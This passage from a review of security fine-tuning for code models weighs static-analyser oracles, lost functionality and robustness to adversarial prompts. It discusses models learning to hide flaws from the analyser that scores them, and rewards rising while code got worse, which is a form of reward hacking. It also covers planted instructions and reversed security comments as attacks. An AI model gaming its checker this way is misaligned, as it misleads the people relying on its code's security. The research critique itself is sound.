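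The team also combined fine-tuning with the checklist in a small trial. The combination reduced severity more than fine-tuning alone in about three-quarters of cases, which suggests that developers who can fine-tune a model should still prompt it for security.

### Would the gains carry over to larger models?

The largest model in ProSec's experiments has 7 billion parameters, and the largest in HexaCoder's has 16 billion. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they may have much less to gain from this training. For example, removing every flaw from Claude Sonnet 5.5's working programs would have raised its secure-and-functional rate on CWEval by only 3.5 points. Such a model would also make fewer mistakes for ProSec to use as training data, although it should be better at repairing them.

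ProSec's gains do not shrink as models grow in the range that Xu and colleagues tested. It reduced the vulnerable code ratio by 8 points for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and by 26 for the largest, CodeLlama-7B. But these models come from different families and were all weak by current standards, so the trend is little evidence of how much a frontier model would gain.

In tests on larger models, ProSec slightly improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *PurpCode*'s comparison, and SecPI improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning also helped GPT-4.1 and other commercial models on programs that the training data covered.

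These results suggest that training for security probably still works above 16 billion parameters. They do not show how much ProSec or HexaCoder would improve a current frontier model, because SecPI uses a different kind of data and the commercial models were trained on hand-written solutions. Open-weight models of moderate size would probably benefit most, since they still write many insecure programs and their users can retrain them.

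## Whether a static analyser's verdict shows that code is secure

The main security results for HexaCoder and ProSec are counts of programs that a static analyser flags. Both methods lower those counts considerably, but sceptics reply that fewer alarms need not mean fewer flaws. Tessa and colleagues argue this in their position paper. With its steps spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Training needs an oracle that can judge thousands of programs without human help, and the usual choice is a static analyser.
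2. Analysers make mistakes. They miss some flaws and flag some safe code.
3. A repair enters the training data if the analyser finds nothing in it. The repair may have removed the flaw, or only rewritten it in a form that no rule matches.
4. A model trained on such repairs can learn to avoid alarms instead of flaws.
5. If the same analyser then scores the trained model, it overlooks the same flaws again, so the score improves either way.

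Almost everyone accepts that static analysers make mistakes, but people disagree about how often a model learns to hide a flaw from the analyser instead of removing it. Testing the model's code with the same analyser cannot show how often this happens.

### One analyser for training and testing

HexaCoder's evaluation is circular in this sense, because CodeQL both selects the training data and counts the flaws in the trained models' code.

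Xu and colleagues very probably tested ProSec with the same analyser they used to build its training data. They do not name the analyser, but they say earlier work commonly used it, and they cite Bhatt and colleagues, who wrote the Insecure Code Detector. PurpleLlama, their main security test, scores answers with that detector. Xu and colleagues rejected unflagged first attempts as training data because code the analyser does not flag may still be insecure, but the same objection applies to the repairs and to the test scores.

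A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the precision (96%) and recall (79%) that Bhatt and colleagues measured for their detector hold for CodeLlama-7B before training, the 52% of its programs that the detector flagged correspond to about 63% that were really insecure. After ProSec training, the detector flagged 26%, which is consistent with very different outcomes:

| CodeLlama-7B | Insecure share of all programs | Insecure share of unflagged programs |
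|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 28% |
| After, if all flaws became rarer by the same proportion | 32% | 9% |
| After, if only flaws the detector can catch became rarer | 38% | 18% |
| After, if the model learned to hide flaws from the detector | 63% | 52% |

Even if training left in place every flaw the detector misses, the share of insecure programs would still fall from 63% to 38%. The gain disappears only if the model has learned to write flaws in forms the detector misses.

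### A flaw that CodeQL missed

Tessa and colleagues give an example of a missed flaw in code from a model trained with SVEN. Shortened and with simpler names, it looks like this:

```python
def check_auth(headers):
    raw = base64.b64decode(headers["AuthToken"])
    try:
        return pickle.loads(raw)
    except pickle.UnpicklingError:
        raise AuthFail("bad token")
```

The function takes a login token from a request's headers and loads it with `pickle`, Python's tool for saving and restoring objects. Loading a pickled object can run commands stored inside it, so an attacker can send a crafted token and run code on the server (CWE-502). The `except` line doesn't prevent this, because it only handles data that fails to load. CodeQL did not flag this code, but Bandit and GPT-4o did.

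CodeQL uses taint tracking to find paths from untrusted data to dangerous operations such as `pickle.loads`. It marks the data as tainted and follows the mark through assignments and function calls. If tracking fails at any step, CodeQL raises no alert. According to Tessa and colleagues, tracking fails at the `try` block.

Another possible explanation is that CodeQL never treated `headers` as untrusted. The function receives it as an ordinary argument, and nothing in the published excerpt shows that it comes from a web request. Running CodeQL on a version without the `try` block would help to settle this. If the missing source is the cause, the problem could affect a lot of generated code, because code models often write fragments without the code that calls them.

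Bandit catches the flaw because its cruder rule flags `pickle.loads` wherever the data comes from. It would therefore also flag a program that safely reloads a file it saved itself. Tessa and colleagues describe analysers in general as matching syntactic patterns, which fits Bandit much better than CodeQL.

The example shows that CodeQL can make a model look more secure than it is. It does not show that training taught the model to evade CodeQL, because SVEN's training pairs came from real commits that people had checked by hand.

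### Disagreement between analysers

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked code from SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that leave the weights unchanged, using three static analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) and two language models. In one comparison, the security score was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. The 33-point gap between CodeQL and Bearer is larger than ProSec's improvement on either of its main models, so a security percentage means little without the name of the analyser.

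Dai and colleagues also found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In their example, a program runs a given backup script and logs the result. It passes the script's name to `bash` as a separate argument, and CodeQL raises no alert. Dai and colleagues count this as command injection because the program does not check the script for malicious commands.

But the task is to run the script, so any correct solution has to run whatever the script contains. Passing the name separately already stops an attacker from adding commands to it. Whether the code is vulnerable depends on who can choose the script, which the task description doesn't specify. Some of the flaws that analysers "miss" are probably debatable in the same way.

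### Whether a trained model judges better

Some researchers would replace the analyser with a language model. Wu and colleagues compared static analysers with SecCoderX's reward model on four collections of labelled code. The reward model had a higher F1 score and was faster on comparable hardware.

F1 is a poor guide to which tool to trust, because a detector that flagged everything would score almost as high as the reward model. An analyser that caught only 30% of the flaws but was right about 80% of its flags would score 44%, even though its flags would be much more reliable.

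One of the four collections comes from ProSec's training data. If half of the programs in it are repaired versions, GPT-4.1's scores imply that it flagged about 61% of the repaired programs as still vulnerable. Assuming the same split in SVEN's data, it also flagged about 50% of the repaired functions there, which people had checked by hand. GPT-4.1 evidently flags secure code too often for its verdicts to show whether ProSec's repairs work.

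### What happens when a model follows the warnings

The most direct evidence comes from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026), which gave models an analyser's warnings at generation time and measured security by other means. The study compared seven strategies on two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. One strategy was plain generation, one had the model criticise its own code, and five used Semgrep or Bandit. In the two strategies that the team designed, the analyser runs after every line. When it flags code, the system deletes that code, shows the model the warning and lets it continue.

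The three benchmarks were chosen to differ in how well analysers suit them. SecEvalPlus, part of CodeSecEval, has security tests. BaxBench runs attacks against complete web backends. RiskyPy contains tasks for which an analyser had already flagged a model's solution, and it uses a language model to judge the answers. The table gives the range across models for working programs written before any guidance. It leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench, where that model wrote only 12 working programs.

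| | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that an analyser flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| BaxBench | 41–61% | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| RiskyPy | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

The analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs in SecEvalPlus. This figure probably overstates how often they miss insecure code, because some of CodeSecEval's tests check for requirements that aren't in the task. Results on RiskyPy are biased in the analysers' favour, since its tasks were selected using their alerts.

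The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on these verdicts, because flagged programs were about as likely to be insecure as working programs overall. On BaxBench, 39% of DeepSeek's working programs that an analyser flagged were open to attack, compared with 41% of all its working programs.

Lunghi and colleagues then measured the effect of guidance in two ways. These are the results on RiskyPy for the strategy that puts the warning in the prompt:

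| | Works and nothing flagged | Works and judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |

All three models improved greatly on the analysers' scores, but only DeepSeek improved on the independent judge's scores, and by much less. Three other strategies that used analyser warnings showed a similar pattern. Across the four strategies and three models, all 12 combinations showed a statistically significant gain on the analysers' scores, but only two did on the judge's.

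The judge is also imperfect. Two experts labelled 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 33, while the judge's labels matched each expert's on 36 or 37. This noise makes real gains harder to detect, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the measured change was zero or negative in seven of the eight comparisons with Qwen models.

Disguised flaws seem to account for only part of the gap. The judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as already secure, and clearing a false alarm improves the analyser's count without making the program safer. In 9% to 12% of cases on RiskyPy, the model cleared the alert and the program still worked but remained insecure. This share is an upper limit for disguised flaws, since the program may have been insecure for an unrelated reason.

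### Breaking a program to satisfy a rule

False alarms can also do harm. BaxBench requires the model to write a server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, so that the tests can reach it from outside its container. A Semgrep rule flags this setting. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

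A server changed in this way typically accepts connections only from its own machine, so it fails the functional tests, and the attacks fail because they cannot reach it. With warnings in the prompt, the share of DeepSeek's servers that attacks could exploit fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

The same mistake could enter a training set. If the analyser wrongly flags something the user requested, the resulting ProSec pair trains the model to leave it out. HexaCoder has a similar weakness because its repair prompt contains the flawed program and CodeQL's findings but no separate description of the task. Neither pipeline runs tests that would detect the missing functionality.

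The November study does not measure how often this happens in HexaCoder or ProSec. Its models received the warnings while generating code, whereas a trained model has only learned from past repairs. The study also did not use CodeQL, which is too slow to run after every line but might have made fewer errors because it tracks data flow.

### Trained models under a different oracle

Some evidence on ProSec comes from CWEval, a test that runs the code. Wu and colleagues scored models before and after ProSec training on CWEval and on CyberSecEval, the source of ProSec's own test. The last column, calculated from their published scores, estimates the share of working code that was secure by dividing the combined score for security and functionality by the score for functionality alone.

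| Before → after ProSec | Secure, CyberSecEval | Secure, CWEval | Secure share of working code, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% → 77.0% | 23.5% → 16.0% | 45% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% → 71.7% | 32.8% → 14.6% | 51% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.3% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 55% → 51% |

All three models improved on CyberSecEval but got worse on CWEval. Much of the decline on CWEval probably comes from broken programs, which tend to fail its security tests too. The last column largely removes that effect and shows no consistent change, so the improvement measured by the detector did not carry over to CWEval.

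This is a problem for ProSec's main result, but the evidence is limited. CWEval has 119 tasks, and each model answered each task only once. Wu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on ProSec data made for CodeLlama. In *PurpCode*'s comparison on CWEval's Python tasks, ProSec did better, but only by about two tasks.

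HexaCoder has better evidence from outside its own oracle, CodeQL, because it also came first in the GoodVibe comparison, where a small language model judged the code. However, that model also only read the code, so it could miss some of the same vulnerabilities as CodeQL.

Le and colleagues' smaller model is the clearest example of the effect that sceptics fear, because its rewards from an analyser kept rising while its code got worse. But that model was trained with reinforcement learning, which gives a model many more chances to exploit an analyser's weaknesses than training on a fixed set of repairs does, so ProSec and HexaCoder are probably less prone to this problem.

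### The case for using analysers anyway

Static analysers can label thousands of programs for every experiment at little cost, which people could not do. An analyser also gives the same verdict on the same code if its version and rules stay the same, and it reports the line and rule behind each warning. The two experts in the November study disagreed on a third of the programs they saw. Hajipour and colleagues never claimed that CodeQL's verdict was more than an approximation.

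An analyser can also miscount flaws and still rank models correctly. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which two scanners found far fewer flaws than a manual search but about the same relative difference between two language models. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), CodeQL found fewer weaknesses than Bandit in the same Python code, but the same prompting technique ranked best with both tools.

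This defence works well for comparing models or prompts developed without the analyser. It is much weaker for HexaCoder and ProSec, because once an analyser's verdicts have influenced one model's training, its errors may no longer affect all the models equally. Lunghi and colleagues' results on RiskyPy show how much the two measures can then differ.

Some warnings do lead to better code. A Semgrep rule recommends replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which usually means changing a line or two. DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 programs by following it and broke two. Under a rule against `eval`, which runs text as code, DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 programs and broke none. The larger Qwen model fixed two of 63 under the same rule and broke 23, because removing `eval` often means restructuring the program. These results suggest that training data from analysers is most reliable for flaws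 with a small, standard fix, or when a strong model writes the repair.

A few bad labels in the training data may not matter much. Keeping programs in the DiSCo dataset that the analyser still flagged made almost no difference to the trained model. Errors in the final scoring are more serious but easier to avoid, since a developer can train with one oracle and test with another.

### A test that could settle it

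The obvious experiment is to attack code from the same models before and after training, using exploit tests that were not used to make the training data. ProSec-trained versions of CodeLlama-7B and two other models are already public. CWEval's tests would be enough to start with, run on perhaps 100 programs per task, the number Santos de Moura and colleagues used, instead of one. If training reduces the share of working programs that are successfully attacked about as much as it reduces the share that the detector flags, the circularity has done little harm.

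The programs must also pass functional tests, because a program can withstand every attack simply by not working, as when a server is unreachable. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* found a wide gap between analyser scores and unit test results.

As a second check, people can examine a random sample of unflagged programs without knowing which model wrote them. In the calculation for CodeLlama-7B, 28% of unflagged programs were insecure before training. Afterwards, the share would be 9% if training had reduced all flaws equally and 52% if it had taught the model to hide them. A hundred programs from each model would be enough to distinguish these two cases, even if the reviewers disagreed about a fair number of the programs.

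## Whether the secured models still write working code

HexaCoder and ProSec both report making models' code safer without making the models less useful. HexaCoder's four models stayed within about 1.5 points of their original HumanEval scores. ProSec's models improved slightly. On a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, their average pass@1 rose from 32.4% to 34.2% for Phi3-mini and from 24.9% to 29.0% for CodeLlama-7B. ProSec suggests that training on security tasks, which are more complex than ordinary ones, may have helped.

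Neither ProSec nor HexaCoder ran the programs that its models wrote for the security tests. Researchers agree that a model can look secure by writing useless code, as Phi3-mini did when ProSec trained it with too little utility data, but they disagree about how much the finished models do this. Critics try to measure it by checking the same program for both security and functionality.

### Two models with the same scores

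Suppose that two models each solve ten ordinary puzzles and write ten web pages that remove a visitor's email address from a mailing list:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pages without a security flaw | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pages that remove the address | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pages that do both | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The usual evaluation covers only the first two rows, so the models look equally good. But Model B never writes a page that is both secure and working. Its eight secure pages leave the address on the list, and the two that remove it are vulnerable.

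When the security and functionality scores come from the same programs, they set a minimum for the share that are both secure and working. If 80% of the programs are secure and 80% work, at least 60% must be both. This minimum can't be calculated when the scores come from different tasks.

### SVEN under a joint measure

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeGuard+, one of the first benchmarks to check both security and correctness automatically. It has 91 tasks in Python and C/C++ covering 34 weakness types. Many come from the Pearce scenarios, which Fu and colleagues reworded to make the answers testable. For example, the original mailing-list task was only to "unsubscribe" the visitor, and the new one is to delete the visitor's address from the database.

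A program counts as secure if neither CodeQL nor the analyser Sonar flags it. The main metric, secure-pass@k, uses the same formula as CWEval's func-sec@k, so secure-pass@1 is the share of programs that are both secure and functional. Fu and colleagues compared it with SVEN's original security rate, which ignores functionality and discards duplicates and programs that do not compile. If a model writes the same flawed program nine times and a secure one once, its SVEN security rate is 50%.

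| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | Untrained | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN's security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| Works | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| Works and is secure | 26.07% | 29.14% |
| Works but is insecure | 23.82% | 13.81% |

In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues describe SVEN's drop from 71.91% to 29.14% as a collapse. Most of that drop is not specific to SVEN, because the untrained model also drops, from 53.65% to 26.07%, when the measure changes in the same way. SVEN's improvement over the untrained model, which shrinks from 18.3 points to 3.1, is more informative.

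The last row shows that SVEN reduced the share of working but insecure programs by 10 percentage points. The share of secure working programs rose by about 3 points, and the share of programs that do not work rose by about 7. That may still be worthwhile for someone who fears an attack more than a crash, but the improvement is much smaller than the original score suggests.

Some tasks went badly wrong. When the task was to greet a visitor by name, SVEN's security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, but the share of programs that were both secure and functional fell from 18% to 4%. On the mailing-list task, that share fell by 74 points. One of SVEN's answers ended with this query:

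```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

The question mark keeps the visitor's input separate from the command, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. But the query only asks the database to return the address it has just received. A working version is just as safe:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Generated code can be made more secure without losing this much functionality. Fu and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and forces certain phrases, such as the name of a safe function, to appear in the output. Compared with a similar decoding method without constraints, it raised the share of CodeGen's programs that were both secure and functional from 33.8% to 51.3%, while the share that worked stayed at about 61%. However, people wrote the constraints for each task, knowing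 which weakness to expect.

### What the broken programs look like

Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt repeatedly, on 1,140 general Python tasks with unit tests. They counted a program as secure only if none of three static analysers flagged it. Every method except constrained decoding substantially lowered the share of programs that were both secure and functional.

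The published figures imply that the untrained version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote working but insecure code for 146 tasks. With SVEN, the model wrote secure but broken code for 69 of those tasks, and with SafeCoder for 20. Dai and colleagues read these programs and found that about three-quarters of SVEN's and 60% of SafeCoder's left out the vulnerable lines. A few of SVEN's were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. A quarter of SafeCoder's still contained a flaw that the analysers had missed.

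Even where DeepSeek's model had already written secure, working code, SVEN led to broken code 59% of the time and SafeCoder 28%. These percentages probably exaggerate the damage, because they cover only tasks on which the original model had succeeded, and it might fail some of those on a second attempt. The overall rates, which avoid this bias, also fell.

### Effective Safety Rate

Neither study tested ProSec or HexaCoder. Wu and colleagues did test ProSec, in the comparison that showed gains for their own SecCoderX. The formula for their Effective Safety Rate (ESR) is:

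ESR = (1/N) · Σ f_i · s_i

Here N is the number of programs, f_i is program i's functionality score from 0 to 1, and s_i is 1 if the program counts as secure and 0 otherwise. On CWEval, f_i is the share of functional tests the program passes. CyberSecEval has no such tests, so Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how well each program met the task's requirements from 0 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

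ESR gives partial credit, unlike the secure-and-functional rate. Suppose one program is secure and passes every test, a second is secure and passes half, and a third is insecure and passes every test. Their ESR is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 50%, but their secure-and-functional rate is 33%. Dai and colleagues use a compromise called SAFE, which gives the second program 0.38 instead of 0.5, for an average of 46%. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the secure-and-functional rate as its main measure because it reflects whether code is ready to deploy, and also reports SAFE to show partial progress.

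The table gives Wu and colleagues' results. Security and functionality are averages over the two benchmarks, and the last column is the relative change in average ESR.

| Model | Version | Secure | Functionality | ESR, CyberSecEval | ESR, CWEval | ESR, average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Untrained | 44.0% | 39.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% | |
| | ProSec | 46.5% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 11.6% | −42% |
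| | SafeCoder | 50.0% | 30.9% | 18.7% | 15.6% | 17.2% | −14% |
| | SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 25.8% | 18.1% | 21.9% | +10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Untrained | 47.6% | 52.4% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 28.4% | |
| | ProSec | 43.1% | 23.5% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 13.1% | −54% |
| | SafeCoder | 44.4% | 37.7% | 22.5% | 16.4% | 19.5% | −31% |
| | SecCoderX | 55.4% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 34.3% | 31.9% | +12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Untrained | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.0% | 32.9% | 32.5% | |
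| | ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 16.1% | 25.0% | 20.5% | −37% |
| | SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 24.3% | 16.0% | 20.2% | −38% |
| | SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 37.3% | 34.3% | 35.8% | +10% |

ProSec and SafeCoder lowered average ESR by 14% to 54%, while SecCoderX raised it by 10% to 12%.

CodeLlama's results with ProSec are the clearest example of a loss of functionality that separate tests can miss. After training, the model's functionality score on security tasks fell from 42.5% to 27.4% on CWEval and from 36.3% to 13.9% on CyberSecEval. Its pass@1 stayed at 25.98% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and rose by about a point on MBPP+. These last two results agree with Xu and colleagues' finding that ProSec preserves utility on ordinary tasks.

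After ProSec training, CodeLlama's programs were less functional on CyberSecEval whether or not they were flagged for a flaw. According to the published scores, average functionality fell from about 33% to 13% for unflagged programs and from about 43% to 19% for flagged ones. If ProSec had only taught the model to leave out dangerous operations, the flagged programs should have kept more of their functionality. The training seems to have made the model worse at this kind of task in general.

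ProSec training also lowered CodeLlama's score on HumanEval+ from 57.3% to 34.8% when the model had ten attempts per problem. The trained model succeeds as often on a single attempt, but its attempts have become more alike, so additional attempts help less. Xu and colleagues report only pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, which does not capture this decline.

SafeCoder's losses on the two Qwen models are less surprising because they also appear on ordinary tasks. Pass@1 on HumanEval+ fell from 75.0% to 54.3% for the smaller model and from 79.9% to 62.1% for the larger, while CodeLlama's score rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. Some of the damage to the Qwen models may come from the general instruction dataset that SafeCoder mixes in rather than from the security training. That dataset may have been better than CodeLlama's original training data but worse than Qwen's.

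### How fair the comparison is to ProSec

SecCoderX's developers had an interest in the result, and three details of their comparison deserve a closer look.

ProSec's developers had not released a trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so Wu and colleagues trained their own on CodeLlama's data. They used ProSec's published training settings, but the "normal" answers in that data came from CodeLlama, which solves 26% of HumanEval+, compared with 80% for Qwen. Training a strong model to prefer a weak model's code could easily make it worse, and Qwen's HumanEval+ score fell to 59.5%. The 37% loss for this model is therefore weak evidence of how ProSec performs when used as intended.

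That objection does not apply to the other two models, which had the largest losses under ProSec. Wu and colleagues describe no retraining for these models, which suggests that they used versions from ProSec's developers.

Gemini's scores on CyberSecEval are another possible source of error. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of its judgments by hand and found the vast majority correct, but they give no exact figure. The unit tests on CWEval generally show a loss of functionality in the same versions as Gemini's scores, though not always of the same size. For the retrained 7-billion-parameter model, Gemini's score fell by more than half and the unit-test score by about a fifth.

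Some answers may also be missing from the security scores. With one answer to each of CWEval's 119 tasks, every score should equal a whole number divided by 119, as the untrained models' scores do. But ProSec's score for the smaller Qwen model, 14.56%, matches 15 out of 103, which suggests that 16 answers were left out of the scoring. If the model failed to write any code for those tasks, its true score is lower. If the test software failed to read the answers, it may have mishandled others as well.

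In *PurpCode*'s comparison, by contrast, ProSec improved on the original model, but only by about two tasks. The evidence against SafeCoder is more consistent, because it did much worse than the original model in the same comparison and slightly worse in *Secure-Instruct*. Wu and colleagues' results cast serious doubt on the claim that ProSec preserves utility on security tasks, but no neutral team has confirmed them yet.

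### An audit without a baseline

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, a January 2026 audit also led by Melissa Tessa, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval with both normal and deliberately altered prompts. The table covers the normal prompts. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the percentages are out of the 670 programs that the models should have written, ten for each of 67 tasks.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
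|---|---|---|---|
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and functional according to unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| "Consensus" of all checks | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

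CodeQL passed 64.8% of SafeCoder's expected programs, but only 3.0% passed the unit tests, which check both functionality and security. One of PromSec's failures shows how this can happen. When asked to write a function called `create_private_key`, PromSec produced a script that creates a strong encryption key but never defines the function, so the tests had nothing to call.

The consensus rates in the last row cannot be right. The audit defines a consensus as a program that passes every analyser and the unit tests, so the consensus rate cannot be higher than the unit-test rate, but it is for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it nearly equals GPT-4o's rate, which suggests that the calculation left out the unit tests. The row therefore overstates the methods' performance, since the correct rates can be no higher than 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%.

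Another mistake makes these methods look worse. According to the abstract, 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs do not work, but in the table these are shares of all expected programs, including those that the analysers flagged. Still, at least 28% of SafeCoder's expected programs, 33% of SVEN's and 58% of PromSec's must have passed CodeQL without running correctly, because the group that passed and the group that did not work are too large to overlap any less.

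The most serious gap is that the audit gives no CodeSecEval results for the models before security training, so nobody can tell how many of the failures the training caused. The audit does score the models that SVEN builds on, but only on HumanEval. Without security training, CodeLlama-7B might also pass the CodeSecEval tests only 3% of the time, since even GPT-5 managed just 22%. The audit also limited SafeCoder's answers to 256 tokens and SVEN's to 300, so some programs may have failed because they were cut short.

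The audit is therefore good evidence that a program can pass CodeQL without working, but it does not show that SafeCoder's training broke the programs. The studies by Fu, Dai and Wu are more useful on that question because they ran the same tasks on models without the security training.

### What would settle the question

The before-and-after exploit tests that could settle the dispute over analysers could also show whether the secured models still write working code. An independent team would need to sort the programs into four groups: secure and working, insecure and working, secure and broken, and insecure and broken. If the first group grows, training has helped. If the second shrinks only because the third grows, training has replaced insecure programs with broken ones. Al Mamun and Uddin's main result is the share of programs that are both secure and working, and they also report security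 and functionality separately, so readers can see such a trade. Missing answers should count as failures, and someone should read a sample of them to check that the model, not the test software, is at fault.

The tasks also have to be easy enough for the models. If a model solves almost none of them before security training, they can reveal little loss of functionality afterwards. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks matched to the models' ability. On its 101 Python tasks, two small models wrote working code for 57% to 72% of the prompts, but only 5% to 10% of the programs were free of Bandit warnings. These rates leave room to detect changes in both functionality and security, although a method that trains on an analyser's output would have to be judged with a different security check.

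A second experiment could test whether broken repairs in the training data make the model write less working code. A researcher could write functional tests for ProSec's or HexaCoder's training tasks, discard the repairs that fail, and retrain the model on the rest. This is practical for HexaCoder, which has only 1,776 repairs. If the retrained model writes more working code than one trained on an equally large unfiltered sample, broken repairs were part of the problem. If it does not, the training method is a more likely cause, and better data alone would not fix that.

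The first experiment matters most for HexaCoder, because none of these comparisons includes it. The audit excluded it and several other methods on the grounds that they lacked reproducible materials or were only small variations on the ones tested. HexaCoder's training on changed tokens may disturb a model less than ProSec's preference optimisation does, but SafeCoder also concentrates on changed tokens and still lost functionality. HumanEval scores cannot show which of these HexaCoder resembles.

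## Whether the training holds under adversarial prompts

The evidence for HexaCoder and ProSec comes from cooperative prompts. The test tasks are ones that models often get wrong, but none includes a request for insecure code or an attempt to mislead the model. Tessa and colleagues argue in a position paper that such tests create a false sense of safety. They see security as a worst-case property, so they consider a system insecure if it fails under adversarial prompts, however well it does on average.

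The term "adversarial prompt" covers four quite different situations. For the greeting page, they would look like this:

- Harmless rewording: a user asks for the same page in other words, perhaps more casually.
- Missing context: the file lacks the comments that would normally explain what it is for.
- A request for insecure code: the user tells the model not to escape the visitor's name.
- A planted instruction: someone else has put that instruction in text the model reads, such as a snippet the user copied from a forum.

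If harmless rewording or missing context makes a model's code less secure, the training is clearly defective, because the user did nothing wrong. A planted instruction is an attack on the user. People disagree about whether a model should obey a user who asks for insecure code.

Neither ProSec nor HexaCoder trains models to handle requests for insecure code or planted instructions. ProSec's rules forbid tasks that request a flaw, and HexaCoder's data consist of ordinary flawed programs and their repairs. Related methods have the same limit. Wu and colleagues define SecCoderX's goal as less insecure code under "non-adversarial prompts", and Thang and colleagues put adversarial prompting outside GoodVibe's scope. A failure under attack would therefore not contradict these papers' claims, but it would still matter to anyone who uses the models.

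### What altered comments do to the security score

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, a January 2026 audit, provides the main evidence on adversarial prompts. It tested neither ProSec nor HexaCoder, and cited a lack of reproducible materials as one reason for leaving out HexaCoder. Its results for SVEN and SafeCoder are the nearest substitute, since both methods also train on pairs of flawed and repaired code.

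The audit first repeated each method's own security test, with CodeQL as the oracle, after changing the comments in the unfinished programs. These are the results for SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B:

| Change to the comments | Programs judged secure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | |
| Reversed security advice, such as an instruction to disable validation | 80.6% | −8.4 points |
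| Informal rewording | 86.3% | −2.7 points |
| Only one comment left | 86.8% | −2.2 points |
| Only one comment left, as a short question | 86.4% | −2.6 points |

SVEN was more sensitive. With normal comments, 93.7% of the programs from its version of CodeGen-2B counted as secure. Reversed advice lowered that share by about 13 points, informal rewording by about 9, and a single short question by only 2.

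The audit concludes that adversarial prompts can "reliably force" SafeCoder to violate its security objective. That overstates the result, because four out of five programs still passed under the most effective attack. In their later position paper, Tessa and colleagues describe the 2.7-point drop as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness".

A neutral paraphrase would probably lower SafeCoder's score by less than the 2.7 points it lost on the informal prompts. The audit's appendix shows that those prompts were casual in tone and also meant to invite the weakness in question.

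In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), general-purpose models wrote less secure code as prompts became less "normative", which roughly means less clear and well formed. The trend stayed almost the same when the researchers varied the words, the syntax and the order of the information. This suggests that vague requests are a bigger risk than unusual phrasing for developers who use models trained to write secure code.

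### The missing comparison

The audit found that SafeCoder's score falls under attack, but it did not run the altered prompts on the models without security training. Its results therefore don't show whether SafeCoder's advantage over the model without that training also shrinks.

Jingxuan He and colleagues originally reported that SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from roughly 60% to 90%. Reversed comments would probably make the untrained model worse too. If its score fell from 60% to 45%, SafeCoder's lead would grow from about 29 points to about 36, and the training would help more under attack than without one. If its score didn't change, the lead would shrink to about 21 points. Running the same altered prompts on plain CodeLlama-7B would show which estimate is closer.

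Reversed security advice in comments made the version with SVEN's insecure prefix *more* secure, raising its share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model were just following the comments, both versions should have become less secure. It seems more likely that unusual comments weaken the influence of either prefix, so the model behaves more like it did originally.

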